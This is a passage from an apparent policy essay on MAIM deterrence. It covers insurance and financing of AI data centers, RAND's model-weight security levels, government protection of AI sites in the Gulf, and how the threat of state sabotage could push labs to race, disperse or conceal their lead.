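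Covert sabotage is harder to insure against, because the parties may never agree on who did it. After the NotPetya malware caused $1.4 billion of losses at the drug company Merck, its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers that their cyber policies must exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country. A ruined training run might not cause that much damage, but Delpuech notes that cover for cyber risk is limited anyway.

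Lenders care about insurance because a data center is often the security for the loan. Delpuech thinks gaps in insurance coverage could limit how much developers can borrow, and lenders may come to prefer sites that an owner could credibly restore. This would favor several replaceable sites over one enormous campus. Delpuech's forecast does not show that the threat of a foreign attack has raised any AI company's interest rate.

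Interest rates would have to rise a long way to stop the race in the example. Without an attack, the extra spending brings in 16, so its cost would have to more than triple, from 5 to above 16. Money is still available, even in the Gulf. Fattah and colleagues report that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI funds ever. State-backed investors may accept risks that a bank would refuse, because their governments want an AI industry for its own sake.

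### Security levels and the openness MAIM needs

Until 2026, data center owners worried mainly about hackers. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Egypt Independent (2026) that protection had largely ignored drones and missiles. Walls, blast-proof panels and similar measures add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center, according to a seller quoted by Fattah and colleagues. Emirati planners are also considering blast-resistant concrete, backup cooling, jamming equipment and interceptors. Brookings doubts that such measures can reliably stop either a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

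For cyber defense, RAND researchers proposed a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, which describe whom a lab can keep from stealing its model:

| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by the best intelligence agencies |
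| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The scale is about theft, but many of its measures, such as vetting staff and restricting access to the computers, also make sabotage by insiders harder. None of its levels protects a lab from a missile or a failed power line.

MAIM depends on rivals being able to see into and damage AI projects, so Delaney suggests that its supporters stop short of security level 5. Barnett and Scher's standard, security that stops criminals but not states, is roughly level 3. At level 4, China could still ruin a training run if it made doing so a top priority, but it might no longer be able to learn through routine spying whether the run is dangerous. At level 5, it would have few options left except force. For people who would rather the United States race, Delaney suggests hardening data centers and spreading training across sites.

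Level 3 therefore suits MAIM best but is bad for companies. A lab that stays at that level lets foreign agencies steal a model that cost billions, and business customers that have their own secrets will prefer a better-protected competitor. A government that wanted labs to remain open to sabotage would have to keep all of them at the same level and justify the policy to their shareholders.

Companies plan to tighten security as their models improve. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended protection at about level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to notice this development above all others. If Google DeepMind follows its plan, foreign spies will lose the ability to observe the project just as it crosses the proposed red line.

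Most advice to governments also favors more security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from Delaney's institute, IAPS, names China and Russia as likely thieves and saboteurs and urges Western countries to act while operators are still building their data centers. Lawfare has published a proposal for minimum standards at data centers that house sensitive AI projects, covering building access, staff checks and inspection of incoming hardware. It also warns that a company choosing a site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone may lose more through theft than it saves.

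### Protection from the government

A company cannot easily buy its own air defenses, so the heaviest protection has to come from a state. Many American experts want the state to provide more of it. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls it a national security priority to keep data centers running, because federal agencies increasingly rely on AI. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends that governments spread data centers out and protect them as critical infrastructure. These recommendations do not establish what any government has promised to pay if a rival destroys a lab's training site.

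A company that sells computing to the armed forces gains a powerful protector, but its site may become a lawful target in war. For this reason, Defense.info describes running commercial and military work in the same building as a liability.

The United States has already helped companies build in a dangerous place. In July 2026, during the war, it lifted its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE and dropped the strict security and reporting requirements that had come with earlier approvals. Just Security objects that lifting the restrictions encourages companies to put vital infrastructure within easy range of Iranian drones. Brookings warns that if much of the US AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, Washington might have to take on new commitments to defend them. American taxpayers and soldiers would then carry part of the risk of locations that companies chose.

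Governments attach conditions to such help, but so far these have mostly concerned loyalty and control of chips. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States. CNAS (2025) recommended safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. Such safeguards protect the American lead that a rival might want to attack.

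A different condition on the government's cover could slow companies down. Suppose an attack would hit both companies in the example, and the government promises to cover only a company that forgoes the extra spending. A company that holds back can expect 60 whether or not the attack comes. One that spends the extra 5 has no cover and can expect 48.2. Covering everyone restores the incentive to race, but under this condition the same public money would leave a company that races 11.8 worse off than one that holds back. However, the government would have to be willing to leave the country's leading lab in ruins after an attack, and the lab might reasonably bet that it would not.

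### How fear of attack could speed up the race

Companies might respond to the threat of attack by hurrying, for example by cutting safety tests. If a project faces a 3 percent risk of attack each month and is safe once it succeeds, it has a 74 percent chance of surviving ten months and an 83 percent chance of surviving six. Finishing four months early is then worth about 10 to a company that would otherwise be sure of winning a prize worth 100, on top of any advantage over competitors.

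Companies might also hide how far ahead they are. In the example, once the chance of an attack on the leader rises above 44 percent, a company would rather be second. It can look second without slowing down, by keeping its best model for internal use and releasing a weaker one. A rival that can't tell who leads has to attack several companies or none, so the threat loses most of its effect on the leader. A building is harder to hide. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" with a map of the UAE campus, whose site was not public at the time.

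Dispersal is the response with the best evidence behind it. The redesign in the UAE is the clearest case, and Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that investors expected businesses to store data in more places and Europe to benefit. Dispersal can strengthen the incentive to race. If one company spreads out its sites and halves the chance that an attack destroys its project when it leads, from 30 to 15 percent, finishing ahead becomes worth 85 to it, and its gain from the extra spending rises from 0.2 to 3.2. The protection is worth 10.5 to a company that races, so it would pay for both the protection and the extra spending.

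Spreading a project out takes time and money, which might slow it at first. It is not yet clear from the account in The Straits Times how much the UAE's new design would affect the project's cost or schedule. There is also no sign in these accounts that an AI company has sped up its research because it feared an attack. The Emirati planners are preparing for more Iranian missiles, but a dispersed network with spare power and its own air defenses would also be harder for a state to disable if it wanted to stop an AI project there.
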